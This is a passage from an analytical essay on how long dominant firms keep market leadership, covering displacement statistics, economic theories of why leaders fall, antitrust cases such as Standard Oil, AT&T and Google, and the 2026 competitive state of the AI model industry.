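| 167 Canadian industries | 9 | 65% | 4.8% |
| 45 Japanese industries | 22 | 60% | 2.3% |
| 97 American brands | 74 | 23% | 2.0% |

The estimated hazard of losing the lead is lower in longer studies. National differences may explain some of this, but a random walk would produce the same pattern, because narrow leads disappear early and wide ones remain. Counts taken decades apart also miss leads that a firm lost and then regained. Extrapolating from short studies is therefore risky. At the British rate, 2% of leaders would last fifty years, and at the American rate, 37% would.

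Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013), in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, followed the leading brands in 125 product categories between 1921 and 2010. The time it took for half of the leaders to lose their position ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. Leadership was most stable in food and household supplies and least stable in clothing and durable goods. Leaders were also more likely to keep their position when the economy was weak. According to Tuck's *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, the researchers' earlier work found that 95% of leading brands keep the lead from one year to the next. At that rate, half of them would lose it in under 14 years.

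Firms that lost the market lead rarely regained it. strategy+business' *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership* reports on who led at seven dates. From one date to the next, the same firm led in 66% of cases, a new firm took the lead in about 30%, and a former leader returned in 4%, or roughly one in nine of the cases where the lead changed hands. Brief losses of the lead were much easier to reverse. In quarterly data from 2003 to 2008, 1,004 brands regained the lead within three quarters, but only 219 regained it over the following thirteen.

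### Displacement before and after 2000

The figures so far are averages over long periods and could hide a recent change. *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) estimates how often one of the four largest firms in a US industry dropped out of the top four. This displacement hazard rose for several decades from 1970, then fell sharply after 2000. EnterpriseAM quotes Bessen as saying that a leading firm's chance of dropping out within four years fell from over 20% to around 10%.

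If those rates continued for fifty years, the chance of never dropping out would rise from about 6% to about 27%. But the high rates around 2000 may have been the exception. Michel notes in a summary of the research that turnover among the 100 largest firms had fallen to lows last seen in the 1970s.

A place in the top four is also far from dominance. A firm that slips from first to fourth does not count as displaced, and all four may have small market shares. The four-year displacement rate for the top four US banks fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s. But *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen, 2023) reports that together they held only 14% of the market in 1997 and 20% by the time it was published.

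Golder, Irwin and Mitra found the opposite trend, with leading brands losing their position faster in recent eras. Both results can be true. Their data go back to 1921, so much of their comparison is with a time before Bessen's series begins, and they added nearly 50 categories of newer technology products. A brand can also lose its lead while its owner remains the leading firm, as when a soap company's new detergent outsells its old one.

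The American trend is weaker in Europe. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders* (Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019. It measures how entrenched the leaders were, how often they changed rank and how much their market shares moved. It treats companies with the same owner as one business group, so changes within a group don't count as competition. Leaders faced about as much competition at the end of the period as at the beginning, with some signs of decline. *Concentration and business dynamics in product markets* (2025), by the same economists, reports a decline in this competition both in broad industries and in narrower product markets.

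### Concentration and profits

Concentration is the combined share of a market held by its largest firms. *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* (Akcigit and Ates, 2019) reviews evidence that concentration has risen in the United States since about 1980. The rise is modest, as the four largest firms' average share of their industry's sales stayed within a few points of 40%. Some official bodies doubt that concentration rose at all, because the industries in government statistics often don't match the markets in which firms compete. In Europe, Calligaris and colleagues found that concentration rose between 2012 and 2021.

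High concentration does not show that the leading firms are secure. Four firms might hold 40% of a market in 1990 and four different firms might hold the same share in 2020. Concentration is stronger evidence of dominance when the same firms stay on top, which is why the fall in displacement matters. Schneck cites a longer-run study of the 100 largest US firms, covering 1909 to 1976, in which very few firms from outside the list reached the top ten within the decades examined.

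Prices have risen relative to costs as well. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) puts the average markup of listed US companies at about 20% in 1980 and 60% now. The markup is the amount by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. Critics say such estimates leave out selling and administrative costs and so exaggerate the increase. The profit share of US national income has also grown.

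Firms' combined profit share can rise without the same firms staying profitable. Dennis Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) examined how far high profits persist, and according to Sutton, Mueller admitted that his verdict was subjective. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the technologies that US listed firms described in their annual reports with other firms' new patents. Firms whose exposure to rivals' innovations was one standard deviation higher had profit growth about 11% lower after one year and 29% lower after five. The method misses unpatented innovations, and exposed firms may differ in other ways, but the growing gap suggests that profits are vulnerable even among large companies.

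Profit can also be a poor guide to how secure a firm's rank is. Bessen and colleagues found that higher markups went with more displacement. This fits Klemperer's "fat-cat" effect, which implies that a firm that keeps its prices low may earn less but be harder to overtake.

### Why leaders have been harder to displace

Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the decline since 2000 to proprietary software, which large firms build for their own use. Walmart's systems track more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stock as demand changes. Big banks use transaction data to tailor credit offers to individual customers. A startup with a better product may still struggle because it can't match these systems. Bessen puts US spending on such software at about $240 billion a year. After 2000, firms grew only half as fast as equally productive firms had in the 1980s and 1990s.

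Leading firms' software investment soared around 2000, which fits the timing of the decline. Quartz reports that the decline was linked to software firms wrote themselves, not software they bought, and had no significant link to research and development spending. Acquisitions don't explain it either, since the top four firms' rate of buying other companies peaked in the mid-1990s and then stayed roughly level. Lobbying showed no relation to how long these firms kept their rank. Bessen and colleagues think software has a causal effect, but firms that expect to keep their position also have more reason to invest in it, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

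Akcigit and Ates offer a broader explanation, which is that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to laggards. In their model, two firms compete in each market and both invest in research. When the firms are level, they compete fiercely and earn low profits, but if one pulls ahead, it takes the whole market and charges more. The laggard can catch up through its own research or by learning from the leader, which Akcigit and Ates call knowledge diffusion.

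In a simplified version, one firm pulls ahead at a rate of 20% a year in a market where firms are level, and laggards catch up at 5% a year through research and 15% through diffusion. In the long run, the share of markets with a clear leader is 20/(20 + 5 + 15), or 50%, and a lead lasts five years on average. If diffusion falls to 5%, the share rises to 67% and the average lead lasts ten years, even though leaders have not become any better at innovating.

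In the full model, slower diffusion also raises markups and profits and lowers workers' share of income, as has happened in the United States. In a companion paper, Akcigit and Ates compared slower diffusion with changes in entry costs, corporate taxes and research subsidies, and found that only slower diffusion could explain all the trends together. They also point to a widening productivity gap between the top 5% of firms and the rest in several countries, although a Dutch study found no such widening in the Netherlands.

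*No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, disputes a report by the Economic Innovation Group that reached a similar conclusion. ITIF objects to the assumptions of the report's model and argues that a wider productivity gap can be beneficial. The dispute is mainly about whether the trend does harm, and a leader that stays ahead by being more productive is still hard to displace.

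The software and diffusion explanations overlap, since complex private software is one kind of knowledge that laggards can't easily copy. Patents and customer data may also make copying harder. The OECD's *Declining business dynamism* adds globalisation and demographic change as contributors. If slow copying is the main cause, the trend could reverse. Bessen gives the example of Amazon, which opened its internal computing systems to paying customers, giving startups access to technology they could not have built.

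### Famous falls and present giants

Many popular claims about dominance rest on lists of examples, and the choice of examples can decide the answer. A list of fallen leaders such as Kodak and Zenith makes it look as if every leader will fall, because it leaves out those that haven't. Daepp and colleagues' data show the same effect. They estimated a half-life of 7 years using only companies that had appeared and disappeared during the study period, and 10 to 12 years when they included companies that were still listed.

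A list of today's giants errs in the other direction, by overstating how long firms usually lead. Even a complete list of current leaders would do this, because long reigns are more likely than short ones to be under way on any given day. With a constant hazard of 6.9% a year, the average reign lasts about 14 years. But today's leaders have, on average, already led for that long and can expect to lead for as long again, so their reigns will average about 29 years.

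The error is much larger when the sample is hand-picked for lasting success. Marketing textbooks used to report that 19 of 25 leading brands from 1923, or 76%, still led their markets sixty years later. Golder traced the claim to a 1983 article in *Advertising Age* and found that the magazine had selected those 25 categories from an original list of 100 because they showed lasting leadership. On the full list, 23% of the leaders were still first in 1997 and 28% had failed. Leads lasted longer where a single brand had dominated a well-known category in 1923, with 42% of those brands still first.

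Golder and Tellis found a similar problem in research on pioneers, the first firms to enter a market. Earlier studies had credited pioneers with lasting advantages but had left out those that didn't survive. Golder and Tellis traced the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed.

Starting with a full list of leaders and following all of them avoids most of these errors, but researchers still have to decide what to do when a market disappears. Golder, Irwin and Mitra dropped products whose popularity had collapsed, such as typewriters and fountain pens. This avoids crediting a firm with dominance over a market that hardly exists any more, but it also leaves out leaders whose customers stopped buying the product, so the true rate of displacement may be higher than they report.

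## Why dominant firms fall

Displacement rates show how often leaders fall, but not why. The reason isn't obvious, because a leader usually has more money, more customers and a better-known name than any newcomer. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson note in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (2012) that antitrust policy often assumes "anything an entrant can do an incumbent can do better". If so, a leader could let newcomers test the market, then copy whatever worked and win. Leaders often do this, so an account of why some fall has to explain what stopped them from doing the same.

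### The profits a new product would replace

One possible reason dominant firms fall is that they have less incentive to innovate than outsiders do. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a monopolist and an outside inventor would gain from the same cost-cutting invention. The invention would replace the monopolist's existing profit with a larger one, so the monopolist would gain only the difference. The outsider has no existing profit to replace, so it would gain the full profit from the invention. Economists call this the replacement effect.

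Arrow assumed that no one else could enter the monopolist's market. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption and got the opposite result. If a rival might patent the invention first, the monopolist has to compare its profit as the inventor with its profit after the rival enters, which may be zero. The monopolist then has a stronger incentive to invent than the rival does, because it would lose more from the rival's entry than the rival would gain.

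A small example shows both effects. Suppose customers buy 20 − *p* thousand units of a part each week when the price is *p* dollars, and the monopolist's cost is $12 a unit. Its most profitable price is $16, at which it sells 4,000 units and earns $16,000 a week. If a new process cut its cost to $10, the monopolist would charge $15 and earn $25,000. A newcomer with the patent would have to charge just under $12, because the old firm could still produce at that cost. The newcomer would make about $2 on each of 8,000 units, or $16,000, and the old firm would sell nothing.

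| Who gets the invention | Weekly gain if cost falls to $10 | Weekly gain if cost falls to $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist that no one can challenge | 25,000 − 16,000 = $9,000 | 81,000 − 16,000 = $65,000 |
| Newcomer | $16,000 | $81,000 |
| Monopolist that would otherwise face the newcomer | 25,000 − 0 = $25,000 | 81,000 − 0 = $81,000 |

The protected monopolist would pay less for the process than the newcomer would, and the exposed monopolist would pay more. The last column shows what Arrow called a drastic invention. At a cost of $2, the most profitable price is $11, which is too low for the old process to compete. The newcomer and the exposed monopolist therefore value the invention equally.

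Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on several assumptions, which Gilbert sets out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006). One is that whoever spends the most on research is practically certain to get the patent. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if spending only raises the chance of success, an incumbent invests less than a newcomer in drastic inventions. The incumbent still earns its $16,000 every week until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. For smaller inventions the incumbent may well invest more, and Gilbert mentions plausible examples where it invests over twice as much.

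A leader may also reduce its effort. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, a firm's past research makes a discovery more likely, so an experienced firm can spend less and still have a good chance of success. That gives a follower a reason to work harder. But in models where a firm is certain to succeed once its total research passes some threshold, a follower that is far enough behind gives up.

The newcomer might also prefer to sell its invention to the monopolist. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if firms can trade patents, the more efficient researcher always wins the race. In the example, the $10 process is worth $16,000 a week to the newcomer and $25,000 to the monopolist, so both would gain from a sale at $20,000 a week. The monopolist would then keep its monopoly even though the newcomer made the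 invention, unless the law blocked the sale.

Because the two effects oppose each other, only data can show which is stronger in a given industry. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013) studied the hard disk drive industry, which went through five disk sizes in about two decades. Only about half of the established makers ever produced the next size, and those that did were roughly two years behind the newcomers.

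Igami built a model of the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, then reran it with one motive removed at a time. To remove the replacement effect, Igami split each established maker into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. The gap between established makers and newcomers shrank by about half. The version published in 2017 attributes at least 57% of the gap to the replacement effect. In the draft, the gap grew by 59% when firms ignored the chance to discourage rivals by moving first, so Gilbert and Newbery's effect was also strong, though not strong enough to cancel Arrow's.

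In the draft, Igami also estimated that established makers could start producing the new drives for less than half what it cost newcomers. These estimates imply that established makers were able to change but chose to wait. Waiting was risky, because their estimated chance of adopting the new size peaked at 37% a year around 1988 and then fell to 1%. By then a dozen firms were making the drives, and another could not expect to recover its costs. But Igami inferred the costs from what firms did, assuming that they forecast the market rationally. If some managers failed to see the new market coming, the model would wrongly treat their delay as a deliberate choice.

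The replacement effect did not stop IBM from introducing System/360 in 1964, a single family of compatible computers meant to replace the company's separate product lines. All the managers of those lines opposed it, but senior management went ahead. For more than two decades, System/360 brought in more revenue than any other computer product line.

### Firms organised around the old product

Other dominant firms want to change but can't. In 1990 Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark distinguished a product's parts from its architecture, the way the parts fit together. A maker of ceiling fans that decides to sell portable ones already understands blades and motors, but has to relearn how they work together in a small, light machine. Firms tend to organize their departments around the parts of the existing product, and their knowledge of how those parts interact turns into unexamined habits. An architectural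 innovation makes those habits wrong, and firms can easily underestimate it because every part looks familiar.

Harvard Business Review's *The Other Disruption* (2016) calls this supply-side disruption. Its example is a series of changes in how firms designed and built aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon chips.

Clayton Christensen's better-known theory is that leading firms fall because they focus on their existing customers. *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (Christensen, 1993) reports that the leading drive makers were quick to develop new components that their main customers wanted, but ignored new kinds of customers, whom newcomers served with smaller drives. Makers of 8-inch drives, for example, sold mostly to builders of minicomputers. Those customers had no use for a smaller drive that stored less, but builders of desktop computers wanted one. The small drives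 then improved until they were good enough for the older customers too, and by then the newcomers had years of experience with them. Christensen later called this pattern disruption and applied it to many other industries.

The theory has fared less well outside disk drives. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's cases and found that only seven fitted all the main parts of the theory. Christensen also chose the cases after their outcomes were known, which makes it hard to tell how many leaders were right to ignore a cheap new product. Even for disk drives, Igami's estimates suggest that what looks like poor vision was partly reluctance to undercut a profitable product. The waves of newcomers did not last, and Igami and Uetake (2016) describe how the industry shrank from a dozen global makers to three over twenty years.

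Both theories leave a puzzle, because a leader that knows about these dangers could set up a small firm inside itself and let it act like a newcomer. IBM did so in 1980, when it allowed a group in Boca Raton, Florida, to design a personal computer in under a year. The group used a microprocessor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, published technical details so that outsiders could write software, and sold the machine through Sears. Frank Cary, the chief executive, protected the group by requiring any manager who objected to travel to headquarters immediately and explain why, and for a year nobody did. By 1984 the unit had more than $4 billion in revenue, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company.

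The size of the personal computer business then became a problem for the rest of IBM. Corporate customers paid high prices for IBM's mainframes, its large central computers, because they trusted the company's reliability. The personal computer market rewarded speed and low prices, so IBM had to take risks there, and some failed. It had to write off many unsold units of the PCjr, a home computer with a widely mocked keyboard, and a later model had faulty disk drives. A start-up could have tolerated such failures, but the mainframe managers feared that their own customers would begin to doubt IBM. The sales force also complained that it earned no commission on computers that Sears sold.

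IBM stopped letting its personal computer unit report directly to the chief executive in 1983 and ended the unit's independence in 1985. Its computers then sold at high prices and came out later than competitors' machines. Compaq, for example, was the first to sell a computer with Intel's 80386 chip. When IBM redesigned the personal computer around proprietary technology that suited its mainframes, eight other manufacturers agreed on their own standard. Microsoft eventually gained the control over the industry that IBM had wanted.

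Bresnahan and colleagues call this a diseconomy of scope, meaning that two businesses do worse together than they would apart. This happens when they must share something, such as a reputation, that each needs in a different form. Separate offices and managers don't help, because customers still see one company. The only complete cure is to sell one of the businesses. In this account, IBM's managers weren't slow or foolish, and protecting the mainframe profits may have been reasonable.

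Microsoft had the same conflict ten years later and survived it. When it released its first web browser in 1995, it was nearly a year behind Netscape. It built up a separate internet division of about 4,500 people, which almost matched Netscape's quality within two and a half years. The division wanted its browser on every computer, while the Windows division wanted to keep it for buyers of the new Windows 95. To get AOL, the largest internet provider, to distribute the browser, Microsoft gave it a place on the Windows desktop, which hurt Microsoft's own online service, MSN. Microsoft won the browser war through these sacrifices, but it then put the browser under the Windows division and, according to Bresnahan and colleagues, had little part in search, online shopping or social networks.

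Neither company lost its original market through this conflict. IBM still led in mainframes after smaller machines had made them less valuable, and Microsoft kept Windows and Office. The theory therefore better explains why a leader fails to win the next market than why it loses its existing one. It also rests on only two companies, chosen partly because their markets and internal organisation are well documented.

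### Products that bypass the old network

Network effects protect a leader from a rival that offers the same thing to fewer users, but they protect it less from a product that makes the network unnecessary. In the 1990s people bought Windows because most programs ran on it, and programmers wrote for Windows because most people had it. Netscape's browser threatened this advantage because a program that ran inside the browser would work on any computer. Bill Gates warned colleagues in 1995 that an independent browser could turn the operating system into a commodity.

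Microsoft used its power over distribution to stop Netscape. Its contracts required computer makers to include Internet Explorer with Windows, and it threatened those that also shipped Netscape's browser. But it couldn't stop software from moving to the browser. Much of the software people use today runs in one, so an office worker can switch from Windows to another system far more easily than in 1995. This has made the network of Windows users less valuable, though most desktop computers still run Windows.

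Kakhbod and colleagues, whose measure of firms' exposure to other firms' patents came up earlier in connection with profits, separate two ways in which an invention elsewhere can hurt a firm. A competitor's better product draws away its customers. An advance in a production method that the firm also uses can raise its costs, because more firms then compete for the same specialists. In their model, if total spending in the market stays the same, the first kind of loss is approximately

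fall in profit = (*θ* − 1) × sum over rivals of (market share × improvement in quality),

where *θ* measures how readily customers switch between products. If *θ* is 4 and a rival with 20% of the market improves its product by 10%, the other firms each lose about 3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 6% of their profit. If the rival has only 1% of the market, they lose 0.3%. A leader could easily overlook a loss that small, even if the rival is about to grow.

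In data from 1997 to 2019, Kakhbod and colleagues found that more exposed firms later lost market share, employed fewer people and earned less. Across whole industries, exposure had no detectable effect on average productivity, but it widened the gap between the fastest- and slowest-growing firms. New technology mostly moved business from some firms to others. But few of the firms in the data were ever dominant, so these results don't show whether a large lead reduces the losses.

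New technology sometimes strengthens the leader. For decades IBM added major advances to its mainframes whether or not it had invented them, so its customers got new technology, such as the networks behind airline reservations and cash machines, without having to leave IBM.

### The people who run the firm, and those who leave

A company acts through people whose interests differ from its own, which creates conflicts that economists call agency problems. Managers may avoid a difficult change that would benefit the owners, and a firm without serious competitors can tolerate this for a long time. Nelson, Williams and colleagues quote the economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life".

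Better pay schemes only partly solve the problem of conflict between divisions. If a chief executive rewards two division heads for their own divisions' results, each has a reason to fight the other. Rewarding both for the whole company's results makes their pay depend less on their own work. Bresnahan and colleagues use this argument to explain why IBM's divisions kept fighting over the company's reputation even though they had the same shareholders.

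Succession is another risk, because a new leader may not protect what the last one did. When John Opel replaced Cary as IBM's chief executive in 1981, he at first kept protecting the personal computer unit, then gradually stopped. The unit had also become far more troublesome by then, so Cary might have done the same. A new leader can also rescue a firm. Lou Gerstner came to IBM from outside in 1993, when it was in serious financial trouble. He abolished the committee process through which its divisions had fought each other, and turned the company towards services.

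Staff can also take what they know to a competitor or start one. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore were among eight people who left William Shockley's semiconductor company in 1957 to found Fairchild, and in 1968 the two left Fairchild to found Intel. Many employers try to prevent this with non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues that these clauses keep practical knowledge from spreading and discourage people from starting firms.

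Losing talented employees doesn't always do a dominant firm much damage. Many of Microsoft's internet specialists quit when the company put the Windows division in charge, but Windows stayed dominant. The evidence on departures is also weaker than the evidence on incentives, because it consists largely of stories about famous firms. Talented employees often leave because a company is already in decline, which makes their departure look like the cause of the decline.

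### Courts and governments

A government can break up a firm or order it to change its behaviour, however well the firm is doing. The best-known American example is Standard Oil, which refined about 90% of the country's oil around 1880. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 companies. By then Standard Oil's share had fallen to roughly two thirds, partly because new oil fields had brought in new competitors. The shareholders received stock in the successor companies and did very well from it. Two of the largest successors, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

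The government both prolonged AT&T's telephone monopoly and ended it. For most of the twentieth century, regulators tolerated the monopoly and controlled its prices. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and in 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms in 1984. One of them, by then called SBC, bought what was left of AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

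Frey credits the breakup, along with pressure on IBM to sell its software separately from its computers, with opening the markets in which internet start-ups later grew. Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, is more critical and describes a long-standing American policy of undermining the country's own leading companies. Both think the policy had real effects, though they disagree about whether it was wise.

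Antitrust action often fails to dislodge the leader. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case thirteen years later, when IBM still dominated mainframes. It sued Microsoft in 1998 over its conduct in the browser war, and in 2000 a judge ordered the company to split in two. An appeals court overturned that order a year later but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its Windows monopoly. The settlement restricted Microsoft's contracts with computer makers, but Windows kept its lead. The case may have made Microsoft more cautious towards young rivals such as Google, but the company's own decision to put Windows first would have had much the same result.

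Google is now in a similar position. The Justice Department and a group of states sued it in October 2020 over the deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained its monopoly. According to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), Mehta issued an opinion on remedies in September 2025 and a final judgment that December. The judgment will govern Google's conduct for six years. Google must share some of its search data with qualified competitors, as PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies* explains, and a technical committee helps carry out the judgment. But Google does not have to sell its Chrome browser.

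Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes Google's argument that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla chose the best search engine for their users. The government replied in a July 2026 brief that the ruling was right and that the lower court should consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that the appeals court takes about a year to decide after a notice of appeal. Google filed its notice in January 2026, so a decision would come in early 2027, more than six years after the suit began, and a leading firm can gain a lot from a delay that long.

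But Google can only delay, because like every firm in these cases, it operates under laws it does not control. It can hire excellent lawyers, but it can't choose the verdict or keep its offices open by force. Dominant firms also depend on the law that restrains them. Microsoft's contracts with computer makers had value because a court would enforce them, and a patent only gives its owner the right to ask a court to stop others from using an invention.

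Frey lists longer patents and licensing rules among the advantages that established companies lobby for. In 1986 the Scottish disk drive maker Rodime obtained a very broad patent, covering the whole idea of a 3.5-inch drive. Several competitors paid for licences before American courts rejected its main claims in 1995 and 1996. Igami estimates that if the courts had upheld the patent in 1988, the drive industry's net benefit to society up to 1998 would have been 48% lower. Despite the licence fees, Rodime announced in 1991 that it would file for bankruptcy and stop making drives.

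Each of these causes can bring down only a dominant party that meets certain conditions, described below. Whether an AI system could fall the same way depends on which of those conditions it would meet.

| Cause | What it presupposes about the dominant party |
|---|---|
| Replacement effect | It values the profits from its present product and can't prevent others from developing a replacement |
| Architectural innovation | Its knowledge is embedded in departments and habits that are slow to change |
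| Disruption | It depends on paying customers and invests in what its best ones want today |
| Conflict between old and new businesses | Its parts have interests of their own but share one reputation |
| Products that bypass the network | Its position rests on users who are free to leave when outsiders offer something else |
| Agency problems | It acts through people whose aims differ from its own |
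| Succession | Its leaders retire or die, and their successors may change course |
| Departing staff | It needs people who can leave and use what they know against it |
| Antitrust and the state | A stronger authority can find it, judge it and enforce the judgment |

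## What the AI industry shows so far

The AI industry offers a more direct test than typewriters or disk drives, because its companies sell the technology that the argument is about. But the industry is young, so its record is better evidence on how leads grow than on how long they last. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so even the longest lead has lasted only four years. Even if leaders lost their place at 6.9% a year, which gives a half-life of ten years, about three quarters of them would still be first after four years.

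### Reasons to expect few winners

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and businesses then adapt to many tasks. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra studied the market for these models in 2024, and INET's *Neural Network Effects* summarises why they thought a few companies might come to dominate it. Training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but running it was relatively cheap, and the same model could edit text, write software and help with medical diagnosis. The early leaders had also secured much of the scarce computing power, data and talent. More users would bring more data for improving the model, and people used to one system might not bother to switch. But Korinek and Vipra considered network effects weaker than in social media.

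At the time, though, they saw fierce competition. By October 2024, 14 companies had built models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. The count slightly overstates how close the followers were to the leaders, because GPT-4 was by then 19 months old.

In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that concentration follows from the technology itself. Developers improve their models mainly by making them larger, which favours companies that can pay for data centres, and each success helps to pay for the next. If so, breaking up one dominant company would only make room for another. Moggi argues from a theory of how industries evolve and does not test the claim statistically. The claim implies that a few firms will share the market and that the same firms will stay ahead, but either could be true without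 the other.

High fixed costs keep small companies out of the AI industry, which supports the first prediction, but they give less support to the second because they don't protect any particular large company. Microsoft could sell copies of one version of Windows for years, but an AI lab has to keep paying for new models. Korinek and Vipra found that labs had multiplied the computing power behind leading models by about 4.1 a year for 15 years. At that rate, a leading model uses about 17 times as much computing power as one from two years earlier. A lab that doesn't increase its budget soon drops out of the lead, however good its last model was.

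### Leaders since 2022

ChatGPT has led among consumers throughout, though the size of its lead depends on the measure. Its share of chatbot users fell below half for the first time in 2026 (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). *ChatGPT Lost Half the Market to Gemini and Claude* (Monavista, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower of 1.1 billion users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Google's Gemini and 245 million for Anthropic's Claude. The published shares match each service's users divided by the total for all services. This method counts a person who uses two chatbots twice, so ChatGPT's share can fall even if it loses no users.

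ChatGPT is still far ahead in use. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) compares visits to the websites and apps of six chatbots in September 2026. Many people seem to have tried a second chatbot and kept ChatGPT as their main one.

Businesses choose differently. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that businesses now spend $177 billion a year on AI, more than four times as much as a year earlier. *Global Enterprise AI Spending Reaches $176.8 Billion* (Yue, 2026) gives the firm's breakdown, which draws on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies. Anthropic's share of spending on direct access to language models rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

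Another survey, on platforms for building agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks), put Anthropic third. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that 162 businesses named their main platform in August.

| Market in 2026 | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users, June | 46% | 28% | 10% |
| Business spending on model access, September | 31% | 9% | 55% |
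| Businesses' main platform for agents, August | 33% | 24% | 11% |

Business spending has become more concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. On Menlo's figures, the three companies' shares give a score of about 2,770 for 2025, equivalent to about three and a half equal firms, and 4,070 for 2026, equivalent to two and a half. In AI coding tools, a market worth $34 billion a year, two companies have 70% of sales and the leader is increasing its lead, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026).

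The ranking of the firms has changed much more than their number. By Menlo's earlier estimates, OpenAI had about half of business spending on model access in 2023 and Anthropic about an eighth. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July despite charging more. A month later, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) described a shift back towards OpenAI in spending data from Ramp, a corporate card issuer.

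First place in quality has changed hands even more often. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models, OpenAI led from 2023 until Anthropic edged ahead in March 2024. OpenAI regained the lead within weeks, Google took first place that August, and xAI, founded in 2023, led in February 2025 before Google overtook it in March. The lead changed at least five times in about a year. A few firms share the top of the market, as Moggi's argument implies, but none has kept first place.

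### How far behind the followers are

Customers usually pay to send questions to a model that runs on its developer's computers. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the models. These open-weight models show how quickly other developers can match a leader.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it.

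| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3. The lags have shown no clear trend since 2024.

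Other measures give different lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. The choice of tests also affects the lag measured for older models. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B was only ten weeks behind in July 2024. But the research firm SemiAnalysis finds that it only matched the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that no open model matched GPT-4o until December 2024.

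All these figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab finishes a model two months before releasing it, a follower that seems three months behind is really five months behind. Followers also hold models back, but probably not for as long. One other comparison uses a model its developer had withheld. In a joint report with another House committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a finding that the latest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That suggests a lag of at least five months in this skill, and longer if Mythos Preview had existed for some time before anyone outside heard of it.

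The followers have also kept up partly by learning from the leaders' models. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from American models, then trained their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation. This is a form of the knowledge diffusion in Akcigit and Ates's model. A lab that kept its strongest model for its own use instead of selling access would give rivals much less to copy, so the short lags of recent years don't show how quickly others could catch up with it.

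The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. A follower three months behind has 71% of the leader's ability if the ability of the best models doubles every six months, but only 50% if it doubles every three months.

### Cheaper for whom?

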